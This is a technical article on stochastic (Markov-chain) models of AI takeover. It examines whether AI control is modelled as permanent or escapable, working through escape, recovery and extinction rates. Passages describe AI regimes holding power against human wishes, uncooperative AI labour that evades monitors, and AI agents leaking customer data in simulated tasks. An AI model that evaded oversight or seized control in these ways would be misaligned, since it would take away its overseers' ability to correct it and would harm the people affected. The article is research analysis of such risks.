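# Absorbing and metastable states in stochastic models of AI takeover

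## The two kinds of model and the terms they use

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take decisive power away from humans and hold it against human wishes. A stochastic model of takeover assigns probabilities to whether and when this might happen, how long AI control might last and where it might lead. The modeler has to decide whether AI control can ever end. A state is absorbing if the system can never leave it. A state is metastable if the system can leave it but stays there for a very long time compared with the other time scales in the model.

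### Takeover and loss of control

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", and their definitions differ on whether humans could get control back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, described scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed this wording to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

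Humanity can still leave a loss-of-control state if regaining control is extremely costly, but not if it is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses this distinction as the first level of its taxonomy. Scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly need a plan for response and recovery. In scenarios where it is impossible, humanity faces a bad future that persists indefinitely, though this need not involve extinction.

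Other definitions of loss of control treat permanence differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not that ability could return. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separate "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but possible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe. Their example of strict loss is human extinction, and they exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their scheme therefore has no clear place for a world in which people are alive but AI systems rule, which is the outcome whose permanence is in dispute here.

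"Loss of control" is a broader term than "takeover". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. In a takeover, AI systems must end up holding the power.

### Why anyone models this with probabilities

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so researchers cannot estimate its probability from past cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts range from those who find loss of control implausible to those who think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. The report also lists probabilistic risk assessment, a way of evaluating risks in complex systems while keeping track of uncertainty, among the methods researchers have adapted to advanced AI.

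A model is useful because its builder has to write down each assumption, and a critic can then point to the one in dispute, but it cannot supply the missing numbers. Ismam, who has an actuarial background, makes this case in an Effective Altruism Forum post about modelling existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a comparably lasting catastrophe. Ismam argues that every model of such risks assumes something about how the danger changes over time, and that most leave this assumption unstated. Stating it as a rate at least lets two modellers see where they differ.

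### States and rates: the patient who can recover and the patient who cannot

The usual tool is a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states at random, with chances that depend only on its present state. A state is a condition that the system can be in. Actuaries use a chain with three states to follow a patient, who may be healthy, sick or dead:

```
Healthy <-----> Sick
   |              |
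   +---> Dead <---+
```

The patient can fall ill and recover any number of times, and can die while healthy or sick. Death is absorbing because no arrow leads out of Dead. Sickness is not absorbing even if it lasts for years, because the patient can still recover or die.

Each arrow has a rate, which is the chance per unit of time of making that move. Over a short interval, the chance of a move is roughly the rate multiplied by the length of the interval. Over longer periods this approximation fails, because the move may already have happened. If a state has a single exit with constant rate x per year, the chance of having left by the end of T years is 1 − e^(−xT), and the mean wait is 1/x years. A rate of 0.01 per year gives a mean wait of 100 years, but only a 63% chance of a move within the first 100. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed 1. For example, a rate of 2 per year means an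 average wait of six months.

Modellers often derive a rate from a probability. Ismam takes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over a century and converts it into a constant rate of 0.000339 per year. Rates need not be constant. An actuary, for example, lets death rates rise with age. In the general approach that QMUL (Queen Mary University of London) teaches actuarial students, they estimate rates from the times between moves and the number of moves of each type. Takeover models have no such data for their central arrows, so those rates have to come from argument, analogy or judgement.

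The restriction to the present state is the Markov property. Daniel (2004), in *Multi-state transition models with actuarial applications*, calls it history independence, meaning that the probabilities for the next step may depend on the date and the subject's current state, but not on earlier states. This assumption makes the calculations tractable, but it is sometimes false. Ismam notes that patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die than patients who fell sick yesterday, which the three-state model cannot represent. Ismam thinks this kind of dependence on the past matters little for existential risks. That seems doubtful for takeover, since an AI regime that has held power for a century may be much harder to remove than one that seized it last week.

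A modeller can fix this fault by splitting a state in two. Daniel does something similar for workers' benefits, with separate states for "temporarily disabled" and "permanently disabled". A temporarily disabled worker may return to work. Daniel sets a permanently disabled worker's chance of return to zero by definition, not from records of workers. The uncertainty is now about which state a newly injured worker enters. The same applies to a state labelled "permanent AI control". It has no exit by definition, so the rate of entry must include only takeovers that would be permanent.

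### The smallest takeover model

Two states are enough to show the choice between the two kinds of model. In state H (human control), humans can still correct, replace or stop AI systems, but could lose that power. In state A (entrenched AI control), AI systems hold decisive power against human wishes and can defend it. The takeover rate λ (lambda) is the rate of moving from H to A.

```
Absorbing version:      H ---λ---> A

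Metastable version:     H ---λ---> A
                        H <--ε---- A
```

The metastable version has one more arrow, with a small escape rate ε (epsilon). Both forms are standard outside this subject. The course notes *Survival Models (MATH3085/6143)* present a one-way model of a life, from alive to dead, and a general two-state model with no absorbing state. The one-way form is familiar among takeover models. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), for example, an AI system that confronts its overseers always wins and enters an absorbing state.

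The same information fits into a table called a rate matrix. Each row gives the rates out of one state, and the diagonal entry is minus the sum of the other entries in the row, so the row adds up to zero.

```
Absorbing version             Metastable version

        to H   to A                   to H   to A
from H   −λ     λ             from H   −λ     λ
from A    0     0             from A    ε    −ε
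```

A row of zeros marks an absorbing state, and it is the quickest thing to look for in someone else's model.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.01 and ε is 0.001 per year. The mean wait for a takeover is then 100 years, and AI control lasts 1,000 years on average. An observer who watched a newly entrenched regime for 50 years would have a 95% chance of seeing it survive under the metastable version and a 100% chance under the absorbing one, so the observer would learn very little from its survival about which version was right.

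Once a model has a return arrow, "AI systems are in control at a given date" and "AI systems have been in control ever since the takeover" are different statements. Daniel warns actuaries about this difference with a two-state example. At each step, a subject in the first state has a 0.4 chance of staying there, and a subject in the second has a 0.8 chance of moving back to the first. A subject who starts in the first state has a 0.64 chance of being there after two steps, but only a 0.16 chance of having stayed there throughout. The difference, 0.48, is the chance of leaving and coming back. In the absorbing version of the takeover model, the two probabilities are equal for state A because nothing that enters A leaves it.

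### What makes a state metastable

The term "metastable" comes from physics. *Metastability of hard-core dynamics on bipartite graphs* (den Hollander, Nardi and Taati, 2018) describes a metastable state as a quasi-equilibrium, in which the system looks settled on a short time scale but small random disturbances eventually move it to a stable state. *Graph Neural Aggregation-diffusion with Metastability* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, which can sit unchanged for a very long time and then turn to water after a spark. A looser example from politics is Portugal's Estado Novo dictatorship, which lasted from 1933 until army officers overthrew it in a single day in April 1974.

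Whether an exit rate is low enough for metastability depends on what it is compared with. Cui and colleagues define metastability by comparing two times. The first is the longest average time the system needs to reach one of its long-lived regions from anywhere outside them. The second is the shortest average time it needs to get from one such region to another. The system is metastable if the first time divided by the second is close to zero, which means that it enters a long-lived region much faster than it moves between them.

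The single state A stands for every form that entrenched AI control could take, with different AI systems in charge, different machinery under their command and different arrangements for the remaining humans. Treating these as one state with a constant exit rate ε is reasonable if the world settles into a typical form of AI control long before that control ends, so that the details of the takeover no longer affect the odds of escape. Den Hollander and colleagues prove a result of this sort for a system of particles on a network, where particles on one set of sites keep particles off the neighbouring sites. In the limit they study, the time to cross from the metastable arrangement to the stable one follows an exponential distribution, as it would with a constant exit rate. No comparable theorem covers AI regimes, so a constant ε is an assumption there, and a slowly strengthening regime would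 violate it.

A takeover model may have to drop one of the physicists' conditions for metastability, that a system which has left its metastable state is unlikely to return. Cui and colleagues report this as one of three conditions that Oliver Penrose and Joel Lebowitz set out in 1971. Water, for example, does not turn back into hydrogen and oxygen on its own. If humans regained control, however, they would be back in H, where the takeover rate λ still applies, and they could lose control again unless something had changed.

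### The remaining states and rates

The last two states are extinction (E), in which no humans are left and none can be brought back, and secured human control (S), in which humans are in control and can no longer lose it.

```
S <---σ--- H ---λ---> A ---μ---> E
           H <---r--- A
```

Both E and S are absorbing, but S is absorbing only by a strong assumption. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes solving the alignment problem from "permanent safety", which means avoiding loss of control perpetually, and does not require permanent safety for a solution. Solving the problem in this weaker sense might leave the world in H with a lower λ and never bring it to S.

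| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Takeover rate | Rate of moving from H to A |
| σ (sigma) | Securing rate | Rate of moving from H to S |
| ε | Escape rate | Rate at which a given AI regime's control ends, whatever follows |
| p | Share of recoveries | Share of escapes that lead back to human control |
| r | Recovery rate | Rate of moving from A to H; r = pε |
| μ (mu) | Extinction rate under AI control | Rate of moving from A to E |
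| T | Horizon | Length of time over which a modeller reads off the answer |

The escape rate and the recovery rate are easy to confuse, but they differ if a rival AI system can displace an AI regime, which ends that regime's control but leaves the world in A. The two-state model excludes this possibility because its only exit from A leads to H, so p equals 1 and r equals ε. As another illustration, suppose that AI regimes fall at a rate of 0.002 per year and that one fall in four returns power to humans. Each regime then lasts 500 years on average. The recovery rate is 0.0005 per year, so the mean wait for recovery is 2,000 years if each successor regime is like the last and extinction does not come first.

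The extinction rate also affects whether A is absorbing. If r is zero but μ is not, humans never regain control, but A is not strictly absorbing because the world can still move from A to E. Similarly, Daniel's permanently disabled workers never return to work but can still die.

The choice between the two versions raises three questions. The first is what happens in the long run, and in particular whether a very small ε leads to a different outcome from an ε of exactly zero. The second is how long escape takes, which is hard to estimate from 1/ε when nobody knows ε to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The third is what "permanent" can mean for a state that the world will probably leave eventually, though perhaps not for longer than human history so far.

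## Defining the states and finding where a model assumes permanence

Each arrow missing from a diagram of a takeover model is an assumption that the direct move between two states has a rate of zero. Four states allow twelve arrows, and the diagram of S, H, A and E has only four. Six of the missing arrows would lead out of S or E, and the other two would run from H to E and from A to S. Leaving out the arrow from H to E assumes that humans who are in control never die out from war, disease or anything else. Leaving out the arrow from A to S assumes that humans who regain control are always at risk of losing it again, at least for a while.

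Some of these zeros are better justified than others. E has no exit by definition, and S has none by assumption. The zero from H to E is a simplification, which a modeller who cares about nuclear war can replace with a small rate. To judge a takeover model, a reader has to find out whether the zeros in the row for AI control are justified and, if so, on what kind of grounds.

### Extinction, disempowerment and "doom"

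*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. It defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence. People may still be alive and even prosperous. In the path the paper sketches, important decisions are transferred to AI systems, human agency erodes, humanity loses the means of restoring its influence, and only then does disempowerment become permanent. The paper calls for a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each step.

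The transfer and the erosion take the world from H to A. Losing the means of restoration is a separate step, which would make the recovery rate r zero. A model with one arrow from H to a state called "permanent disempowerment" merges these steps, which makes an argument that AI systems could seize power seem to support a claim about how long they would keep it.

Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. By that definition, humans would be extinct in a world with no living humans but with viable frozen embryos and machines able to raise children from them. That world would not be in state E, which also requires that no one can bring humans back. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a living population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that inferring extinction from the loss of reproduction requires explicit biological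 and technological assumptions.

Many discussions skip these distinctions. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an introduction to a model by the AI research group EleutherAI, uses "P(doom)" for the probability of AI takeover, though others often use it for the probability of extinction. Treating the two as interchangeable in a Markov chain changes the answer.

Suppose a modeller merges A (AI control) and E (extinction) into a single state D, for doom. A world in A returns to human control at rate r, while a world in E returns at rate zero. D can have one constant exit rate only if these rates are equal, so r must be zero. To keep D in the chain, the modeller therefore has to make it absorbing. This makes AI control permanent in the model because extinction is permanent, even if nobody has argued that AI control would last forever.

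The modeller might instead give D an average exit rate, but that average changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that many worlds enter A on the same day, with a recovery rate of 0.0005 per year and an extinction rate under AI control of 0.001 per year. Among the worlds still in D, the rate of return starts at 0.0005, then falls to 0.00045 after 100 years and 0.00015 after 1,000 years, because by then most of the remaining worlds are extinct. Each surviving AI regime in this example is as likely to be removed in a given year as it was at the start, but someone who saw only the merged state might conclude that AI regimes become harder to remove with age.

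### Escape and recovery

If one AI regime can replace another, the rate matrix contains the recovery rate r but not the escape rate ε. To show regime collapses that leave the world in A, a modeller has to split A into at least two states, for example A₁ for the first regime and A₂ for its successors.

If every regime is alike, the mean time to recovery follows from counting regimes. Each lasts 1/ε years on average. Each fall has a chance p of returning power to humans, so it takes 1/p regimes on average before one of them gives way to human control. The mean time to recovery is then

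```
1/p regimes × 1/ε years per regime = 1/(pε) = 1/r
```

provided that extinction does not come first. With ε at 0.002 and p at one in four, four regimes of 500 years each make up the 2,000-year wait in the earlier example.

That result depends on the assumption that successors resemble the first regime. Suppose the first regime is the same as before, but any AI system able to overthrow it is better at holding power, so later regimes last 2,000 years on average and only one fall in ten returns power to humans. Once a successor is in place, the mean wait for humans to regain power is 20,000 years. Measured from the start of the first regime, the mean wait is 500 years plus three-quarters of 20,000, or 15,500 years. The first regime still falls after 500 years on average, so an estimate of ε from that regime alone would miss the whole difference.

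For the same reason, data on how long regimes last can help estimate ε but not p, so the modeller still needs a separate argument about p. The modeller also needs to specify which state follows a fall that does not restore human control. Most such falls may lead to another AI regime, but a war between AI systems could kill everyone, and extinctions of that kind should be counted in the extinction rate μ as well as in ε.

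### When permanence comes with the definitions

Ismam's continuous-time Markov chain is a good place to start looking for assumed permanence because Ismam lists all of its rates. It has one state in which civilisation continues and eleven absorbing states, one for each danger on Toby Ord's list, including unaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human ones). Ismam converts each of Ord's probabilities into a rate and, for demonstration only, adds an assumption about how the rate changes over time.

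| Danger | Ord's chance over 100 years | Ismam's rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 0.00000714 at first, then rising |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.000339 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | 0.000339 |
| Other human-made risks | 2% | 0.0002 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | A constant baseline plus a temporary peak |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.0000000678 at first, doubling every 10 years |
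| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | 0.00001 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.000001 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.01% | 0.000001 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | 0.00000001 |
| Stellar explosion | 0.0000001% | 0.00000000001 |

The chain gives a 17.8% chance of some catastrophe within 100 years and an expected wait of 194 years. The formula printed for the AI rate cannot have produced these results, because it doubles the rate every five years. The rate would reach about 7.5 per year by the end of the century, making an AI catastrophe almost certain before then. Doubling every ten years from the same starting rate gives Ord's 10% and reproduces the 194-year wait.

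The 194-year average depends on what the model assumes after year 100. From that point, Ismam holds the AI rate constant and sets the climate rate to zero, since both would otherwise grow without limit. Civilisation has an 82% chance of reaching year 100, and the average wait after that is about 122 years. The period after year 100 therefore contributes 100 of the 194 years, and AI accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk in that period.

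Both headline figures measure the time until an AI catastrophe begins, so they would be the same whether AI control was permanent or lasted a single year. Permanence matters once someone uses the chain to describe what happens afterwards. In the list of results, Ismam calls the mean wait the "expected time until extinction", and also proposes using the chain to compute how many years of human life to expect. Both uses are right for an asteroid that kills everyone but wrong for an AI regime under which billions of people go on living, and the chain does not distinguish between these cases.

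Ismam gives no argument that AI control would last, and arguably does not need one, because the takeover rate is derived from Ord's estimates. Those estimates are for existential catastrophes, so they exclude a takeover that humans later reversed unless it did comparably lasting damage. The AI state therefore has no exit by definition, like Daniel's category of permanently disabled workers. A modeller who wants to add an escape rate first has to raise the entry rate to cover all takeovers, because the existing rate covers only inescapable ones. If a third of takeovers would be permanent, for example, the takeover rate has to be three times the one derived from Ord.

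A much smaller case shows another way definitions can decide the outcome. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and code. It covers sequences of steps that are individually harmless but harmful together. For example, an agent asked to share a summary of customer feedback might read customer records, save them to a file and email the file outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of them to estimate how agents move between five levels of risk.

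| From \ to | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

These entries are probabilities per step, not rates, so an absorbing state has a 1 on the diagonal instead of a row of zeros. Making "violated" absorbing is easy to defend, since a sent email can't be taken back. But the table also has no entries below the diagonal, so risk never falls. This follows mostly from how the risk level is defined. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has seen and the most powerful tool it has used so far, neither of which can go down. It also depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone, which may change in either direction. Every agent therefore reaches a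 violation with probability 1 if it runs long enough.

In the runs themselves, agents committed violations in all 100 of the research and communication runs, but in only 3% of the code-debugging runs and 4% of the system-administration runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori warn that violation is certain only for agents that run indefinitely without supervision, while real agents finish their tasks and stop. Their chain has no state for a finished task. If it had one, violation would no longer be certain in the long run. The average run had 8.3 steps, so suppose for illustration that an agent at the critical level has a 0.12 chance of finishing at each step and a 0.07 chance of a violation. The chance that the violation comes first is then 0.07/(0.07 + 0.12), or 37%.

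Secured human control has the same role in a takeover model as the finished task would have here. If a model omits that state and keeps a constant takeover rate, however small, takeover is certain in the long run. It may be reasonable to treat a state as absorbing but not to treat reaching it as certain, so the two assumptions need separate checks.

Lumping also gives a misleading result in the agent data. When all tasks are pooled, an agent at the mild level has a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, while an agent at the critical level has a 30% chance. Critical looks safer than mild because mild states occur more often in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within a single type of task, higher levels carry higher risk. A state called "AI control" that pools different regimes could mislead in the same way.

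### Permanence in a model without a rate matrix

Some models have no rate matrix to inspect. EleutherAI's 2026 model is a set of differential equations, so the same inputs always produce the same path. Its results vary only because EleutherAI reruns the equations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The closest thing to an absorbing state in such a model is a fixed point, where every rate of change is zero. A fixed point can be unstable, meaning that a small disturbance moves the system away from it, so an auditor also has to check its stability.

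The model divides the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to produce successors that help with oversight and correction, while uncooperative labour tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and that pass on the same tendency. The model classifies behaviour task by task, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools. Humans also help build AI, but the amount of human labour is fixed, so its share shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows.

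Cooperative labour sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, through oversights or a poor understanding of training. EleutherAI calls this leakage and estimates it at 6.2% of what cooperative labour produces. The model has no leakage in the other direction because, EleutherAI argues, neglect and error tend to erode cooperation and are unlikely to restore it. Monitoring counteracts leakage. Humans and cooperative AI systems document and fix kinds of misbehaviour, and each fix stops some uncooperative labour. In the central estimate, 70% of the stopped labour is lost and 30% becomes cooperative. Uncooperative labour also develops ways of evading the monitors.

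In the central estimate, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, and about 35% of its randomly drawn futures stay below 10%. According to the introduction to the model, small changes to the central path lead to full takeover.

Whether full takeover would be permanent in this model depends on how the uncooperative share changes. In EleutherAI's notation, q_u, q_c and q_h are the amounts of uncooperative, cooperative and human labour relative to all AI labour. O_fix is the fraction of misbehaviour that existing fixes cover, and δ is the fraction of stopped labour that is lost. k_cu and k_hu measure leakage from cooperative AI and from humans, and k_uu measures how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour.

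```
G = k_cu·q_c + k_hu·q_h + k_uu·q_u
F = q_c + q_h + k_uu·q_u − δ·O_fix·G

uncooperative share of new labour = (1 − O_fix)·G / F
```

The uncooperative share of labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour. Suppose that all AI labour is uncooperative, no humans are left in the process and no fixes are in place, so q_u is 1 and q_c, q_h and O_fix are zero. Then G and F both equal k_uu, so all new labour is uncooperative and the share stays at 1. No new coverage appears either, because there are no humans or cooperative AI systems to do the monitoring.

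This fixed point also requires that no backlog of documented but unfixed problems remains. The equations turn such a backlog into fixes at a constant rate, even when nobody is left to do the fixing. Those fixes would convert some uncooperative labour into cooperative labour, so the cooperative pool would reappear. This recovery is a quirk of the equations and gives no reason to expect the same in the real world.

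The next step tests whether a small cooperative share x grows when put back into the all-uncooperative world. This is a calculation from EleutherAI's equations and central values, not one of its findings. Both pools reproduce equally well in the central estimate, so k_uu is 1. The small pool also does some monitoring, and once the stocks of monitoring and evasion settle, fixed problems amount to about 0.56x, compared with an evasion stock of about 3.01 in the same units.

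```
Reproduction after leakage:     (1 − 0.062)·x       = 0.938·x
Coverage by fixes (O_fix):      0.56·x / 3.01       = 0.186·x
Labour converted by fixes:      (1 − 0.7)·0.186·x   = 0.056·x
Cooperative share of new labour:                      0.994·x
```

The result is slightly less than x, so the cooperative share shrinks. It loses 0.062 to leakage for each unit of its own size and gains back only 0.056 from fixes. For other values, a small cooperative share grows only if

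```
k_uu + k_cu − 1  <  (1 − δ)·φ·c_m / (c_0 + a·c_m/k_uu)
```

where φ is the fraction of documented problems that have fixes (0.56), c_m is how fast labour produces monitoring, c_0 is how fast misbehaviour becomes harder to observe as AI labour grows, and a is the advantage of evasion over monitoring. The left side is the handicap that cooperative labour has in reproducing itself. The right side is what it wins back through fixes.

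With the central values, the all-uncooperative state is stable, but only barely. AI labour would have to double more than 100 times for a small cooperative share to fall by half. If monitoring is already in balance, a cooperative share above roughly 7% would instead grow until the system returned to the central result of 25% uncooperative labour. The state also stops being stable if δ is 0.66 instead of 0.7. EleutherAI describes δ as the parameter with the weakest evidence and gives a range from 0.3 to 1. It found that the value of δ hardly affected its published results, but that value does determine whether the all-uncooperative state is stable.

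The assumption that leakage runs only one way matters even more. If uncooperative labour accidentally produced cooperative successors at a rate of only 0.0002, about one three-hundredth of the leakage in the other direction, the stable all-uncooperative state would no longer exist, and the system would eventually drift back to a mostly cooperative mix. The argument that errors rarely restore cooperation supports a small reverse rate but not a rate of exactly zero, and the long-run outcome here depends on which one the model uses.

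None of this is evidence that a real AI takeover would be reversible. EleutherAI warns that the model is valid only while cooperative labour is much larger than uncooperative labour. The equations leave out the possibility that a large uncooperative pool attacks or captures the cooperative one, and the cooperative pool might also run out of capacity to suppress it. On the other hand, people who saw widespread misbehaviour might move money from expanding AI to making it safe. EleutherAI sees no meaningful difference in this model between a high uncooperative share and complete dominance.

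The warning also limits what EleutherAI can say about permanence. Its account of the oversight race opens with the idea that falling behind leads to "a stable loss of control". In an appendix, it argues that temporary swings towards uncooperative AI are dangerous because they raise the risk of permanent loss of control, while swings the other way add little safety. This asymmetry requires a region from which the system does not return. At the central values, the equations contain such a region, but only by a narrow margin, and it lies in the range where EleutherAI does not trust them.

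### Permanence argued in words

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the policy research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They focus on decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

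In this framework, AI can erode human agency by removing humans from decisions or by joining the groups that decide. It can also control the agenda by choosing which options humans vote on. Agenda control makes the border between H and A hard to draw, because humans might remain, on paper, the only members of every decisive coalition. Whether the world is still in H then depends on whether they could correct or stop the AI systems that choose their options.

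Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and they treat it as the point of irreversibility to watch for. But the definition only describes who can decide what at a given date, not whether that arrangement can later change. A small group of human rulers would also fit it, and such groups have lost power many times. To derive irreversibility, a model would need a rule for how coalitions change over time and a proof that no permitted change leads out of the end state.

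The case for irreversibility that Boudreaux makes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, does not rest on a proof of this kind. He gives three reasons in ordinary language:

- AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, and they might not.
- Humans would depend on AI, and might lack the skills to take control even if they had an opportunity.
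- Removing AI systems from all the institutions that use them would be very costly and complex.

Each of these reasons supports a low recovery rate, but they affect different parts of it. The first rules out voluntary handover but doesn't cover a regime that loses power against its will. The loss of skills lowers p, because humans might be unable to replace a regime that falls. The difficulty of removal could lower both p and ε, since an arrangement that is hard to dismantle tends to persist even when people want to dismantle it. None of the three implies a rate of zero, and Boudreaux, who writes "might not", does not claim one. Whether they make the rate very small is an empirical question.

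One recommendation in Moon and Boudreaux would help with that question. They want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making if AI took over more of it, which would mean keeping up the necessary expertise and institutions. These tests would take place while humans were still in charge, so they could not measure r directly, but they could show how fast the ability to recover is disappearing.

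### Collapse as a catastrophe with a way back

None of these four models has a rate of return from AI control to human control. By contrast, models of civilisational collapse that allow recovery need a transition back from the collapsed state. Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse "irreversible" only if it permanently destroys the capacity for a viable human future. Humanity can recover from other collapses, in their sense, by keeping or restoring enough of that capacity, even without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies.

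A modeller can therefore give collapse its own state, C, with one exit back to H and another to E.

```
H <-----> C -----> E
```

Suppose a collapsed civilisation recovers at a rate of 0.01 per year and dies out at a rate of 0.001 per year. A collapse then lasts about 90 years on average, and ten out of eleven end in recovery. If the modeller deletes the recovery arrow and changes nothing else, the chance that a collapse ends in extinction rises from 9% to 100%, with no new evidence about how dangerous collapse is.

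Ismam's framework can include a state like C. Ismam suggests adding "elevated" states, such as a world with 3°C of warming, which make other catastrophes more likely without being catastrophes themselves, and compares them to sickness in the patient model. A collapsed civilisation would play the same role, since the world could then get better or worse.

State A, like C, can lead to recovery or extinction, each at its own rate. A collapsed society may lack food, knowledge or people, but the definition of collapse does not imply that anyone is trying to prevent recovery. Entrenched AI control includes a ruler that can defend its position, so a modeller who borrowed a recovery rate from studies of collapse would probably set r too high. This difference justifies a lower transition rate from A to H, but setting that rate to zero requires a further argument.

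## Long-run outcomes with and without an escape rate

Setting the recovery rate r to zero completely changes some of a takeover model's predictions and barely affects others. The size of the change depends on how far ahead the modeller looks and on which states the world can reach after humans regain control.

### Two states, after a century and in the long run

If A (AI control) is absorbing, a world that starts in H (human control) is in A at time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), the chance that a takeover has happened by then. For any λ above zero, this tends to 1 as t grows.

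With recovery, the calculation has to follow moves in both directions. Let a be the chance that the world is in A at time t. It grows as worlds in H undergo a takeover and shrinks as worlds in A recover:

```
da/dt = λ·(1 − a) − r·a

a = λ/(λ + r) · (1 − e^(−(λ + r)t))
```

The exponential term shrinks to zero over time, which leaves λ/(λ + r) as the long-run probability of AI control. The average durations give the same result. With λ at 0.01 and r at 0.0001 per year, spells of human control average 100 years and spells of AI control average 10,000. The world therefore spends an average of 10,000 of every 10,100 years under AI control, or 99.0%, compared with 100% in the absorbing version. After 100 years, the probability of AI control is 62.9% with recovery and 63.2% without.

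The 99.0% figure is both the probability that the system is in A at a distant date and the share of time it spends in A along almost any single history. Sandholm explains in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the long-run distribution has both meanings for chains in which every state can eventually lead to every other. Neither value depends on the starting state. In the absorbing version, the share of time in A also tends to 100%, but only because a single spell of AI control never ends.

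In the models so far, recovery has made little difference because humans who regain control face the same takeover rate as before. But they might be more careful after seeing how the takeover happened. A modeller can represent this by giving regained human control its own state, H₂, with its own takeover rate λ₂.

```
H ---λ---> A ---r----> H₂
           A <---λ₂--- H₂
```

The world never returns to H, so in the long run it is in either A or H₂, and the probability that it is in A tends to λ₂/(λ₂ + r). If λ₂ is 0.00001 per year, this probability is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

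| Years from the start | A absorbing | Recovery, same takeover rate | Recovery, then safer human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.2% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 39.7% |
| Long run | 100% | 99.0% | 9.1% |

After a century the three versions give almost the same result, and the last one diverges from the other two only over thousands of years. The fall to 9.1% depends on r being ten times λ₂. If r were a tenth of λ₂, the long-run chance of AI control would be 90.9%. A modeller who argues carefully for a recovery rate but reuses λ for the second spell of human control has therefore left the more important number, λ₂, unexamined. That rate could also be higher than λ, for instance if people came out of a long period of AI rule with few of the skills they need to govern.

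### The chance of ending in secured human control

If a model includes S (secured human control) and E (extinction), and the world can always reach at least one of them, it eventually enters one and stays there. The useful long-run quantity is then the chance that it ends in S. Let h be this chance for a world now in H, and a the chance for a world now in A.

From H, the world moves next to S with probability σ/(σ + λ) and to A with probability λ/(σ + λ). From A, it returns to H with probability r/(r + μ) and moves to E with probability μ/(r + μ). A world that returns to H is in the same position as before, so its chance is h again.

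```
h = (σ + λ·a) / (σ + λ)
a = r·h / (r + μ)
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

```
h = σ / (σ + λμ/(r + μ))
```

The term λμ/(r + μ) is the takeover rate multiplied by the chance that a period of AI control ends in extinction. It can be read as the rate of fatal takeovers, so h is the chance that humans secure their control before a fatal takeover begins. Takeovers that end in recovery delay the final outcome but do not change the odds.

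If σ equals λ, so that humans in control are as likely to secure it as to lose it, the results are:

| Recovery and extinction rates | Chance of ending in S from H | Chance of ending in S from A |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0, μ above 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| r = μ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| r = 9μ | 10/11 | 9/11 |
| μ = 0, r above 0 | 1 | 1 |

These results depend on r and μ only through their ratio. If AI control gives way to human control at a rate of r = 0.01 per year and to extinction at μ = 0.1 per year, the chance of ending in S from H is 52%. If r = 0.0001 and μ = 0.00001, the chance is 92%. Recovery is a hundred times slower in the second case, but humans usually survive long enough for it to happen. Knowing that r is tiny is therefore little help in predicting the final outcome unless r is compared with μ. The comparison should use r, not ε, which may be much larger because an AI regime can fall to a rival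 AI.

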